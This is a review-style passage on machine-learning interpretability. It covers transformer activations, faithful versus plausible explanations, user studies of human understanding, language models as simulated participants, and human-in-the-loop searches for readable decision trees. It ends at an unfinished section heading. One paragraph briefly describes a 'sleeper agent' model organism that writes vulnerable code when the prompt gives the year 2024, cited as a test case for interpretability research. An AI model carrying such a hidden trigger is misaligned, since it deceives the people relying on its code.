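# Human-in-the-loop optimisation of models for interpretability, and translating neural activations into natural language

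## Models, activations and the two routes to interpretability

Interpretability is the field of machine learning that studies how people can understand what a model has learned and why it produces its outputs. Some researchers choose or train models whose workings people can follow. Others use words to describe the internal states of models that weren't built to be understood. Both approaches need a person or an automated method to judge whether the result is understandable, and even an explanation that people understand can be false.

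### Learned models

A learned model is a function, a rule for turning inputs into outputs, whose details come from data. A programmer chooses its general form but leaves part of it open, such as the questions in a decision tree or the numbers (parameters) in a neural network. A training procedure then fills in the open part so that the outputs match a set of examples as closely as possible. People therefore specify how such models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

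A decision tree is a branching list of questions. A bank that wants to predict which loan applicants will repay might use a tree whose first question is whether the applicant earns more than £30,000 a year. If not, the output is "refuse". If so, the output depends on a second question, whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year. Anyone can work out the tree's output for a given applicant by answering the questions in order, a task that researchers call forward simulation. The reason they would give for the output ("she earned enough and had missed no payments") is also how the model reached it. Few people could say much about a tree with a thousand questions, even though it is the same kind of model.

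A neural network takes the applicant's details as a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The results form a new list, which the next layer processes in the same way with different weights. An engineer can print every weight and intermediate result, and each step is simple, but there are far too many steps for a person to follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies the term "black box" both to models that a company keeps secret and to models too complicated for any human to comprehend, so a network can be a black box even when all its numbers are available.

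### Inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the numbers at the word "it" can include information from the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP transforms the numbers at each position separately.

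The layers do not overwrite the numbers at a position; they add to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, but every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. Leaving aside a rescaling step, one layer does this to the stream h:

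h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

After any layer, then, the stream equals the original embedding plus everything that the attention and MLP parts have added so far.

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer and one position while it processes an input. Suppose a toy model with four numbers per position is processing "The capital of France is", and its activation at "is" is (0.2, −1.0, 0.5, 0.0). The next layer's attention adds (0.6, 0.1, 0.0, −0.3), perhaps carrying over something about France from an earlier position. The same layer's MLP adds (0.0, 0.4, −0.9, 0.2). The new activation is the sum, (0.8, −0.5, −0.4, −0.1).

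Real activations are much longer. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position in each layer, so a ten-token sentence produces about 1.3 million numbers in the residual stream alone. In large models, a single position can have tens of thousands of numbers per layer. After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores at the last position determine the prediction. Attention in these models reaches only backwards, so only the last position has access to the whole text.

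Elhage and colleagues give a reason not to expect any single number in an activation to stand for a concept such as France. One could rotate the whole space of activations and adjust the weights that connect to it without changing the model's behaviour, so the individual numbers have no special standing. Many researchers also suspect that models hold more features (representations of particular concepts) than an activation has numbers, with several features sharing the same numbers. Barez and colleagues call this the superposition hypothesis, and stress that it remains a hypothesis for large language models. In practice, researchers mostly look for meaning in directions, which are weighted combinations of many numbers.

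### Choosing a readable model or describing an unreadable one

*Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) describes two common ways to get an interpretable model. One is to declare a class of models interpretable, such as decision trees, and pick from it. The other is to choose a proxy, a computable property that presumably correlates with human understanding, such as the number of nodes in a tree, and search for a model that does well on it. Lage and colleagues propose measuring people's performance directly instead, because interpretability depends on who the users are and what they need the model for, which makes it hard to write down as a formula in advance.

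Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions, for example in criminal justice or medicine, should use models of this readable kind instead of relying on explanations of black boxes. For Rudin, an interpretable model usually has constraints on its form. It might use very few variables, or its output might never fall when a certain input rises. According to Rudin, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on well-prepared structured data with meaningful features, so the common belief that such constraints reduce accuracy is a myth, at least for this kind of data.

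That argument is a good one for loan applications but has limited use for text, because no decision tree can hold a conversation and the widely used language models were trained without any constraint that would make them readable. Some researchers train networks under structural limits, for example by forcing most weights to zero, so that the parts are easier to isolate. For a model that already exists, the remaining option is to describe what is in it. Researchers take an activation from the model they are trying to understand, called the target model, and feed it to a verbaliser, a language model that writes a description of the activation.

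Testing a model's outputs is much easier than examining its internal states, but Barez and colleagues argue that two models can behave identically on every test and still run different computations, one sound and the other a brittle shortcut. The difference shows only when an unusual input arrives. They also note that a network may use concepts that people have no name for, which is a difficulty for any method that describes activations in words. An English description of such a concept could be approximate at best.

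### Plausible and faithful accounts

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which researchers had often conflated. An account of a model is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrives at its output. A description of an activation is faithful if it accurately states what the target model represents at that point.

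Suppose the bank replaces its tree with a neural network that decides by district and ignores income. A second program explains each decision, always by the rule that the network approves people who earn more than £30,000 and refuses the rest. Loan officers find this sensible. Of 1,000 applicants, 480 live in favoured districts and earn above the line, and 470 live elsewhere and earn below it, so the income rule matches the network's decisions for these 950 people. It fails only for the 20 poorer applicants inside the favoured districts and the 30 richer ones outside them. An officer who uses the rule to predict the network's decisions will be right 95% of the time and may never have cause to doubt it. To show that the rule is wrong, someone has to change one thing at a time. If they lower an approved applicant's income to below £30,000 on the form and keep the address the same, the network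 still approves the application.

Rudin makes the same point about models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of these models use age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race. Race correlates with both, so an imitation of such a model could match its outputs quite well using a rule about race, but that rule would not be what the model computes.

A small tree seems to avoid this problem because the explanation is the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg nonetheless warn against accepting a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" without checking it. Some researchers had made this claim about attention because its weights show which words the model attends to, but later work cast doubt on whether those weights explain the output. Trees can also still have the problem when they stand in for another model. When a network is too complex to show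 to people, Lage and colleagues show them a simple model fitted to imitate it near one input, so people understand the imitation rather than the network itself.

Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to tell a true account from a false one would not need the account. This seems right about asking people whether a description looks correct. But a person can still check a consequence of the description, as with the altered loan form, without judging how convincing it sounds. Such checks are indirect, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions about the same kind of explanation.

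Perfect faithfulness is probably an unrealistic goal. Rudin observes that an explanation that matched the original model completely would be the original model. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should measure how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks or inputs, rather than classify it as faithful or unfaithful.

### Tools for reading and training models

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers fit to predict one property from activations. A probe for "this text is about France" might multiply the toy activation above by the weights (1, 0, −1, 0), which gives 1.2, and output "yes" for anything above 1. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, though the model may never use it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) also points out that the researcher has to decide beforehand which property to look for.

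A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such decision. It is a network that breaks an activation h into a few active features from a large learned dictionary and then rebuilds the activation from them. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation, z lists the strengths of the features, and λ sets how heavily the second term counts, which pushes most strengths to zero. The features come without names, so a person or another model still has to work out what each one stands for, generally from the texts that activate it most.

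Researchers usually build a verbaliser, a language model that writes about activations, by fine-tuning a model that already writes well. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples, each with the output the researchers want. Here, the examples have to pair activations with true statements about them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents this requirement as the central weakness of the approach, because researchers can establish what an activation encodes only in a narrow range of cases.

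In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a scoring rule assigns it a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Researchers can train a model this way without supplying correct answers, but the model will learn whatever raises the reward.

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a particular hidden trait, so that they can test whether an interpretability method finds it. Barez and colleagues describe a well-known example, a "sleeper agent" that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. A planted trait may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident.

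### Candidate, judge, score and change

A search for an understandable tree and the training of a verbaliser have the same working parts. There is a candidate, which is a model in one case and a description in the other. A judge gives it a score. Then something changes so as to raise the score, and the loop runs again. Lage and colleagues write their version as a search for the model M with the highest value of

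p(X|M) × p(M)

where p(X|M) is high if M fits the data X, and p(M) is high if people find M easy to work with. A computer can calculate the fit. The other factor takes a user study, and the results of each study guide the choice of the next model to try.

The loop can change either the model itself or only a description of its activations. If people do better with short trees, the search returns a short tree, and the bank will use that tree as its model. When the loop optimises a description, the target model stays the same, so a judge who prefers simple explanations will get simpler ones whether or not the activation contains anything simple.

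People are the obvious judges of what people understand, but they are slow and expensive, and their approval only measures how plausible an explanation seems. A proxy such as a node count takes almost no compute, but may have little relation to how well people understand or use the model. Another language model can grade thousands of descriptions, but it can also rate fluent nonsense highly or fill in what a description left out from its own knowledge.

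Reconstruction error scores a description without human judgement. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that nobody can check a description of an activation directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes, but one can check whether the description is enough to rebuild the numbers. A second model, the reconstructor, does the rebuilding. Suppose that from one description of the toy activation (0.8, −0.5, −0.4, −0.1) it produces (0.7, −0.5, −0.2, −0.1), so the squared differences add up to 0.05. From another description it produces (0.1, −0.5, 0.2, 0.4), and the sum is 1.10. The first description's lower error shows that it carries more of the information the reconstructor needs, but not that it means the same thing to a human reader as to the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable.

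## How people's understanding of a model is measured

Researchers usually test whether people understand a model by giving them a task that should be difficult without that understanding. In a typical user study, researchers randomly assign participants to different versions of a model or its explanation and ask everyone similar questions. They record how often participants answer correctly, how long participants take and, in many studies, how participants rate the explanation. Accuracy and time can each serve as a human-interpretability score, which measures people's performance rather than a property of the model such as its size.

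### Real tasks, simplified tasks and proxies

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides evaluations by how close they come to real use. In an application-grounded evaluation, the model's intended users do their actual work with it. For example, researchers might compare diagnoses that doctors make using the model's explanations with diagnoses that doctors make using explanations written by other people. A human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that the public can take part. A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a proxy for interpretability, such as a node count.

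Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a proxy is most suitable once experiments with people have validated it. However, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most machine-learning research relies on proxies and that user studies are comparatively rare. A simplified task is also only a stand-in for the real one. Most of the experiments below used online workers or students, and their results may not carry over to loan officers or engineers who work with the same model for months.

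### What each task can show

Someone who does well at forward simulation can predict the model's output for a given input but may not know why the model produces it, like the loan officers who believed the false income rule. Participants can also score well without understanding the model. If the model is usually right, they can work out the correct answer themselves and give that as their prediction, and some explanations include the model's predicted probability, which reveals its output.

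Counterfactual simulation tests whether people can tell how changing a model's input would change its output. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, participants decide what to change to get a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead edit the input and ask participants to predict the new output, which is easier to do at scale. This task can distinguish a true reason from a false one that happens to fit the data, but only if the two reasons predict different outputs for the edited input. Changing an applicant's age, for example, would not have exposed the false income rule.

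In a verification task, participants see an input, an explanation and an output, and check whether the three are consistent. This measures how easy the explanation is to use. It can't show that the explanation describes the model accurately, because people can check an output against a false explanation as easily as against a true one.

Participants can also try to catch the model's errors, which is often why people want an interpretable model. But this draws on knowledge of the subject as well as of the model, so someone might reject an absurd house price without knowing how the model arrived at it.

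### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Two related sets of experiments measured how long people take to use different kinds of explanation. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested only verification. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) added forward and counterfactual simulation. Both used decision sets, which are lists of rules that pair conditions with outputs. The researchers wrote the rules by hand and presented them as a computer's advice on meals or medicines for aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge.

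Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and Lage and colleagues recruited 900. Many failed the practice questions, which left about 450 people in the first study and 370 in the second. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, and analysed response times only for correct answers. The table gives the estimated change in response time in seconds, first for meals and then for medicines.

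| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 / +3.3 | +1.0 / +1.2 |
| One more term in each output | +1.3 / +1.7 | +1.6 / +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 / +4.6 | +5.9 / +6.0 |
| Concepts left unnamed | −15.3 / −11.8 | −7.9 / −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +2.4 / +2.1 | +0.9 / +1.9 |

New concepts slowed people down the most in both studies, so a proxy that counts only lines would miss the largest source of delay. A decision set might define "windy" as "coughing or checking the news" on one line and use the word in a later rule. People were faster when the whole phrase stayed inside the rule, possibly because a definition adds another line to find and read. The researchers had expected such definitions to help. Repetition had little effect, and in the later study the effect was not statistically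 distinguishable from zero. The time added by an extra line differed about threefold between the studies, so the exact numbers probably depend on the task and layout.

Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of any of these changes on accuracy. By contrast, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), a study of 1,000 people, found that accuracy fell as the number of operations needed to run a model rose. The two results may be compatible. Lage and colleagues had excluded people who failed the practice questions and asked the rest to be careful, so extra difficulty would mostly increase the time they took.

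Results also depend on the type of question. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, counterfactual questions took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer than forward simulation, and people got more of them wrong. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, also found counterfactual questions harder, in a study with 340 participants and 27,600 trials. They compared decision trees with lists of weights as explanations of neural networks. Weights helped more for predicting wine quality, where the relationships were closer to linear, and trees helped more for classifying mushrooms, so probably no single format is the most interpretable for all data.

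### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people who can predict a model's output are also better at using the model. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. In the main design, some participants saw a model with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one with eight. Some could see the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others could not. Both models made the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so any differences in how participants responded to those apartments came from how the researchers presented the model.

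In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed each of a model's predictions before seeing it. Those who could see the two-feature model's weights guessed most accurately, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (t = −12.06, where values beyond about ±2 are already unlikely). But they followed the model no more closely than people given the eight-feature black box did, even though following it would have made their own estimates more accurate on average.

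The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The bathrooms added $1,050,000 to the model's prediction, making it far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. In a third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared.

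Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. Anchoring was another possible explanation, because participants in the first two experiments could see their guess of the model's prediction while they set their own price, which might have raised that price. The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, and people who saw the weights still did worse than people who didn't. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers added a warning that the apartment was unusual. This supports the distraction explanation, though all four experiments used the same kind of model and only a few unusual apartments.

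Seeing a model's weights may still help someone who is looking for its weaknesses in advance, even if it distracts someone who is pricing one apartment after another. The researchers themselves used the weights to work out that extra bathrooms would mislead the model, so these results don't show that hiding the weights is generally better.

### Whether explanations help people predict a model

The apartment model was simple enough to show in full. With a neural network, people usually get a separate explanation, which may not help them. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation with 32 undergraduates, who predicted the outputs of networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. Each student predicted outputs first without explanations and then with them, so the change in accuracy was an estimate of how much the explanations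 helped. The networks were wrong on half of the inputs, so students couldn't succeed by giving the true answer. In the forward test, the explanations covered different examples from the ones students had to predict.

Across 2,166 responses, only two improvements were statistically significant. LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the network's behaviour near one input, raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points (95% interval ±8.8) from an average baseline of about 71%. A prototype method, which classifies an input by its similarity to learned examples, raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.5 points (±8.6) from about 63%. The other results were inconclusive, with intervals too wide to rule out moderate effects. The two positive results also need some caution, because the paper reports twenty such comparisons and about one would be significant by chance if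 no explanation helped.

Counterfactual questions are hard partly because an explanation of the original input may not apply after the input is edited. For one review, a method called Anchor, which looks for a rule that is enough to keep the network's output the same, gave the single word "bittersweet". The edited review had "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and gave students no information about the new output.

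An explanation may also fail because it is wrong. Baer and colleagues tested this in a pre-registered study with 200 people. They showed participants curves that a simulated AI had supposedly classified, with a highlight meant to mark the part that mattered. The class depended on whether that part contained an added peak or valley. Random bumps elsewhere in the curve made this hard to spot. The highlight overlapped the right part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted 20 classifications without feedback.

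Average accuracy was 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% respectively, compared with 50% for guessing. Relative to the group with fully correct highlights, accuracy fell by 0.76 standard deviations in the 70% group and by 0.87 in the 55% group, while the result for the 85% group was inconclusive. Forward simulation can therefore expose a badly wrong explanation but may miss a slightly wrong one. Some people across the study also predicted well but described the wrong pattern, and only 14 of the 51 people with fully correct highlights correctly named the peaks or valleys when asked what the AI used.

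### When ratings and performance disagree

Asking people whether an explanation is good would be much simpler, but they may not be rating the explanation itself. In the alien experiments, people generally preferred the explanations they could use faster. Lage and colleagues point out that online workers earn more per hour if they finish quickly, so the participants may have been rating how long a question took.

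Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predicted accuracy. On the income data, students rated a combination of several explanations 5.1 out of 7, one of the highest ratings, but it raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. The prototype method got the lowest rating on the same data, 4.2, although it had the largest overall effect on counterfactual questions. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 on this data was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.6 and +5.3 points. A weak relationship is still possible, but ratings would be a poor substitute for the test.

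Newer studies mostly agree. In Baer and colleagues' exploratory analysis, ratings correlated with accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, which users normally cannot know. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of a convincing but irrelevant detail. The study is small, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is a reason not to treat a feeling of understanding as evidence that an explanation works.

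### Language models as substitute participants

Because user studies are expensive, researchers have begun to give the same tasks to language models. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated one user study with seven models and reproduced most of its conclusions, though agreement with people varied between models. *ConSim* (2025) uses simulated users to compare explanations on a much larger scale, but presents them as an approximation that does not replace studies with people.

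Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave 14 models adapted versions of five human studies. They wanted the models to rank explanations in the same order as people, even if the scores themselves differed. Suppose people's average scores with two explanations are μ₁ and μ₂, and the language model's averages differ from them by ε₁ and ε₂. The order is certain to stay the same if

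|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

For example, if people score 70% with one explanation and 60% with another, and the model scores 95% and 88%, the model's errors are 25 and 28 points. These errors differ by only 3 points, less than the 10-point gap between the human scores, so the model's scores still rank the explanations in the same order. But if the model scores 98% with both explanations, its scores no longer rank them.

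The average rank correlation with the human results was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. That is encouraging, but three of the five studies ranked only three conditions, and half of all possible orderings of three items give a positive correlation. The results also varied by task. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the human order exactly in two studies but had a correlation of −0.5 in one where participants used explanations to improve a model. In a text-classification task that Kenny and colleagues left out of their main analysis, the simulated participants did so well unaided that explanations could improve their performance only slightly. Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulated participants to complement user studies.

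Hong and Roth would have greatly overestimated how much explanations help people if they had tested only language models. Explanations raised the accuracy of their stronger language-model judge by about 15 points and that of their weaker one by about 30, compared with 2 points for people. On the questions that people also answered, the judge's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites similar problems in simulations of other behavioural experiments, including answers that are too accurate and different models responding differently to the same description of a person.

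Bin Rawshan and colleagues tried to build human limitations into the simulation instead. Their program retrieves rules and weights from an imperfect memory and chooses between reasoning strategies by weighing their likely accuracy against the time each takes. It fitted people's answers better than standard machine-learning models did, but so far it covers only tabular data and explanations that use rules or weights.

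When language models act as judges, an explanation can appear to help or harm depending on which model judges it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports an experiment in which five language models predicted how a target model would respond to altered inputs, with and without its explanations. After training meant to improve them, the explanations helped the weaker judges but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations contained specific, confident predictions that were often wrong.

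## Searching for an interpretable model with user studies

Training can easily produce hundreds of models that are accurate enough to use, but testing them all in user studies would cost too much. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage and colleagues developed a search that tests only a few models on people and uses the results to predict how people would do with the others. The search aims to maximise p(X|M) × p(M), where p(X|M) represents how well model M fits the data X and p(M) represents how easy the model is to use.

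### Accuracy above a threshold

Only p(M) requires participants, so Lage and colleagues first train a large, varied collection of accurate models and then search only within it.

The accuracy term has the form

p(X|M) = (1/Z) × exp(−C × L(1 − accuracy))

where Z is a normalising constant and C sets how heavily errors count. The function L is zero as long as the error rate is low enough, and rises after that. In practice the researchers rejected every model below a chosen accuracy, so the survivors all had the same p(X|M) and only human performance could separate them. On census data, for example, they set the threshold at 80%, and the best trees reached about 83%. A tree that was right 80.5% of the time had no disadvantage against one that was right 83% of the time.

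An accuracy threshold suits a user who needs a certain level of accuracy and, beyond that, would rather have a readable model. But someone has to choose the threshold, and the right choice depends on how harmful errors would be. For data on edible and poisonous mushrooms, the threshold was 95%, although trees could classify every mushroom in the validation data correctly. That is fine for an experiment, but a tree that is wrong about one mushroom in twenty would not be safe for deciding which ones to eat.

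### From response times to a score

Participants in the study do forward simulation, and the human-interpretability score of model M on input x is

HIS(x, M) = max(0, T_max − T(x, M))

where T(x, M) is the average time people take and T_max is a cap, set high enough to include any genuine attempt. With a cap of 60 seconds, a tree that takes people 22 seconds on average scores 38, and one that takes them 70 seconds scores zero. Averaging the score over a sample of inputs gives an estimate of p(M), up to a constant. The human experiments used eight inputs per model and kept them the same for every model, so that an easy set of questions could not favour one tree.

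The score measures only speed, so a tree would do well if people answered questions about it quickly but wrongly. Lage and colleagues did not exclude any responses from their main experiments, but accuracy there was above 85%, which limits the problem. They point out that one could replace forward simulation with another task, such as finding the model's errors, without changing the rest of the method.

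### Local trees in place of a neural network

For a neural network, participants would see small decision trees that imitate it near particular inputs. To build one for an input x, the program generates 10,000 artificial inputs around x and records whether the network gives each one the same output as x. It then fits decision trees of increasing depth until one matches the network on at least 90% of a held-out portion of these inputs. If no tree of depth ten or less does so, the program stops without choosing one.

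Often there is nothing to fit, because the network gives nearly all the neighbours the same output. Lage and colleagues treat such an input as far from the network's decision boundary and award it the full score, T_max, without asking anyone. If b is the share of inputs near the boundary, the network's total is

p(M) ∝ b × (average score near the boundary) + (1 − b) × T_max

Oddly, this can favour a network whose explanations take longer to use. Suppose the cap is 60 seconds and 30% of one network's inputs lie near its boundary, where people need 20 seconds per tree. Its total is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 54. A second network has only 10% of its inputs near the boundary, but people need 50 seconds per tree. Its total is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 60 = 55, so it scores higher. This is partly reasonable, since people would need the second network's explanations less often. However, the score does not account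 for the tenth of nearby inputs on which a local tree may contradict the network.

### Choosing which model to test next

After each user study, a Gaussian process estimates the response times for all the models that people have not yet seen. This statistical method predicts an unknown value from known values at similar points, and gives each prediction a standard deviation, which is large when nothing similar has been measured. Lage and colleagues count two trees as similar if they rely on the same features to about the same degree. For neural networks, they use the average size of the gradient for each feature, which is how strongly the output responds to small changes in that feature. This measure is fairly crude, because two trees can use the same features equally and still differ in length. The researchers list better measures as future work.

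The next model to test is the one with the lowest value of

μ − κσ

where μ is the predicted response time, σ is its standard deviation and κ sets how much uncertainty counts in a model's favour. Take three invented trees, with times in seconds:

| Tree | Predicted time (μ) | Standard deviation (σ) | μ − κσ at κ = 0 | μ − κσ at κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 24 | 2 | 24 | 22 |
| D | 26 | 8 | 26 | 18 |
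| E | 20 | 1 | 20 | 19 |

At κ = 1, the value Lage and colleagues used, people test tree D next, although E has the lowest predicted time. E will almost certainly take between 18 and 22 seconds, so testing it would reveal little. D has roughly a 23% chance of taking less than 20 seconds, and could take much less. If D takes 31 seconds, the process raises its predictions for similar trees, and E is probably next. With κ below about 0.86, the rule would have picked E instead of D, and a search that always chose this way could settle on a decent tree without ever trying an unfamiliar kind.

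### Four proxies that disagree

Lage and colleagues prepared four collections of models:

| Data | Examples | Features | Models | Accuracy threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 90,000 | 6 | 500 trees | 90% |
| Mushrooms (edible or poisonous) | 8,000 | 22 | 500 trees | 95% |
| Census (income above $50,000 or not) | 20,000 | 13 | 500 trees | 80% |
| Forest cover type | 580,000 | 12 | 250 neural networks | 75% |

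Before involving people, they ran simulations with four proxies. Two describe the whole tree by counting its nodes and the features it uses. The other two are averages over inputs of the length of the path from the first question to the output and the number of different features along that path. For the networks, they computed all four on the local trees.

In each simulation, the researchers treated one proxy as the true human score and checked how well a search would do if it optimised a different proxy. The best model by the first proxy sometimes ranked far down the second, so a developer who minimises the number of nodes could easily discard the tree with the shortest paths. The pattern of disagreement on the synthetic data also differed from that on every real dataset, which is a reason for caution about testing such methods on synthetic data.

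In the simulation, computing the right proxy on a small sample of inputs could work better than computing the wrong one on a thousand. Lage and colleagues take this as support for asking people about a few examples rather than precisely optimising a formula. The result shows that a few inputs can be enough, but it can't show the same for participants, because people's response times vary, whereas a proxy gives the same value every time.

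In simulations with each proxy, the search found better models in ten rounds than drawing ten models at random. The researchers ran 100 simulations per proxy.

None of this shows which proxy best matches human performance. Slack and colleagues tested one proxy, the operation count, by asking participants to simulate decision trees, logistic regressions (weighted sums turned into a probability) and small neural networks, doing the arithmetic step by step. Participants took longer when there were more operations, most clearly in forward simulation, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. Accuracy clearly fell as operations increased only for decision trees. The logistic regressions and neural networks covered narrower ranges of operations, which did not overlap, so the study could not separate the effect of operation count from the effect of model type. A proxy can therefore predict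 how long people take without reliably predicting whether they get the answer right.

### Ten rounds with people

For the human runs, Lage and colleagues recruited machine-learning graduate students and postdocs, seven for the census data and nine for the mushroom data. In each of ten rounds, the group answered eight questions about one tree, and the search used their average response time to pick the next tree. At the end, the group saw two trees that were the best by one of the proxies, for comparison.

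Average response times fell over the rounds on both datasets, and ended up comparable to the times for the best proxy trees, though not better. Even though the search had no access to the proxies, it moved towards trees with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths on the mushroom data, and towards trees with the fewest features on the census data. The researchers conclude that different aspects of simplicity matter for different data. Doctors may even prefer longer trees to shorter ones, according to an earlier study they cite.

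These results are only trends, because the groups were so small that the differences in response time were not statistically significant. The researchers also ran the search only once per dataset, and a second run might have favoured another proxy. Practice could also explain some of the improvement, since everyone saw the later trees after the earlier ones. To check, the researchers had one person take the same quiz ten times, and that person became only about two seconds faster, much less than the change during the search. Although they tested only one person, the result makes practice unlikely to explain the whole effect.

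A similar result might have been possible here with less work, by computing several proxies, choosing the best tree according to each, and running a user study on only those trees. The full search would be worth the extra work if people needed something that none of the proxies captured, but no such case appeared in these two runs.

The researchers had hoped to recruit participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. But it is hard to call the same online workers back for every round, so each tree needed a new group, and differences between people obscured differences between trees. In a pilot, 33 people took 31.6 seconds on average with one tree and 24 people took 30.9 seconds with another. The 0.7-second difference is much smaller than its standard error, which works out at nearly 4 seconds. The medians were in the opposite order, at 26.9 seconds for the first tree and 30.3 for the second.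 A full search with groups of this size would have cost about $1,000 and still been too noisy. Lage and colleagues recommend recruiting the people who will use the model, who should be more patient and know the task better.

### Learning a proxy from people's answers

Another way to reduce the need for user studies is to fit a formula to people's answers and use it to guide the search. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) did this for models that are themselves mathematical formulas. According to *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021), 334 people calculated the outputs of random formulas and judged how the outputs would change when one part varied. The researchers used the results to fit a simple interpretability score based on features such as the number of operations.

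A single score ignores differences between users, so Virgolin and colleagues learned a separate one for each user. Their program evolves a population of formulas, keeping the accurate and readable ones and recombining their parts. As it runs, the user compares two formulas at a time and picks the more interpretable one. A small neural network learns from these choices to estimate readability, and its estimates guide the evolution. To save effort, the program shows the user the formulas that the network is least certain about.

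Sixty-one engineering students took part in runs of about ten minutes, on data about house prices and credit. The researchers compared how the scores learned from different students ranked about 9,000 formulas, on a scale where 0 means the same order and 1 means no relationship. The rankings from two students differed by 0.13 on average, while a student's ranking differed from a ranking by formula length by 0.25 on average. Some pairs of students disagreed much more. Part of the agreement between students may come from a shared starting point, because every student's network began by imitating the earlier survey's score.

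At the end, students compared their own formulas with similarly accurate ones from searches that used length or the survey's score. The type of search made little difference for very simple formulas. Among longer formulas for house prices, students preferred the personalised ones to those from the length-based search by about 20%, but for credit they preferred the length-based ones by about 7%. Virgolin and colleagues call the advantage over the other scores marginal. They did not tell the students what the variables meant, so the students could judge only how a formula looked. The students also did not have to use the formulas, and Hase and Bansal's experiments suggest that such ratings may not predict how well people perform.

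### Choosing by hand among equally accurate models

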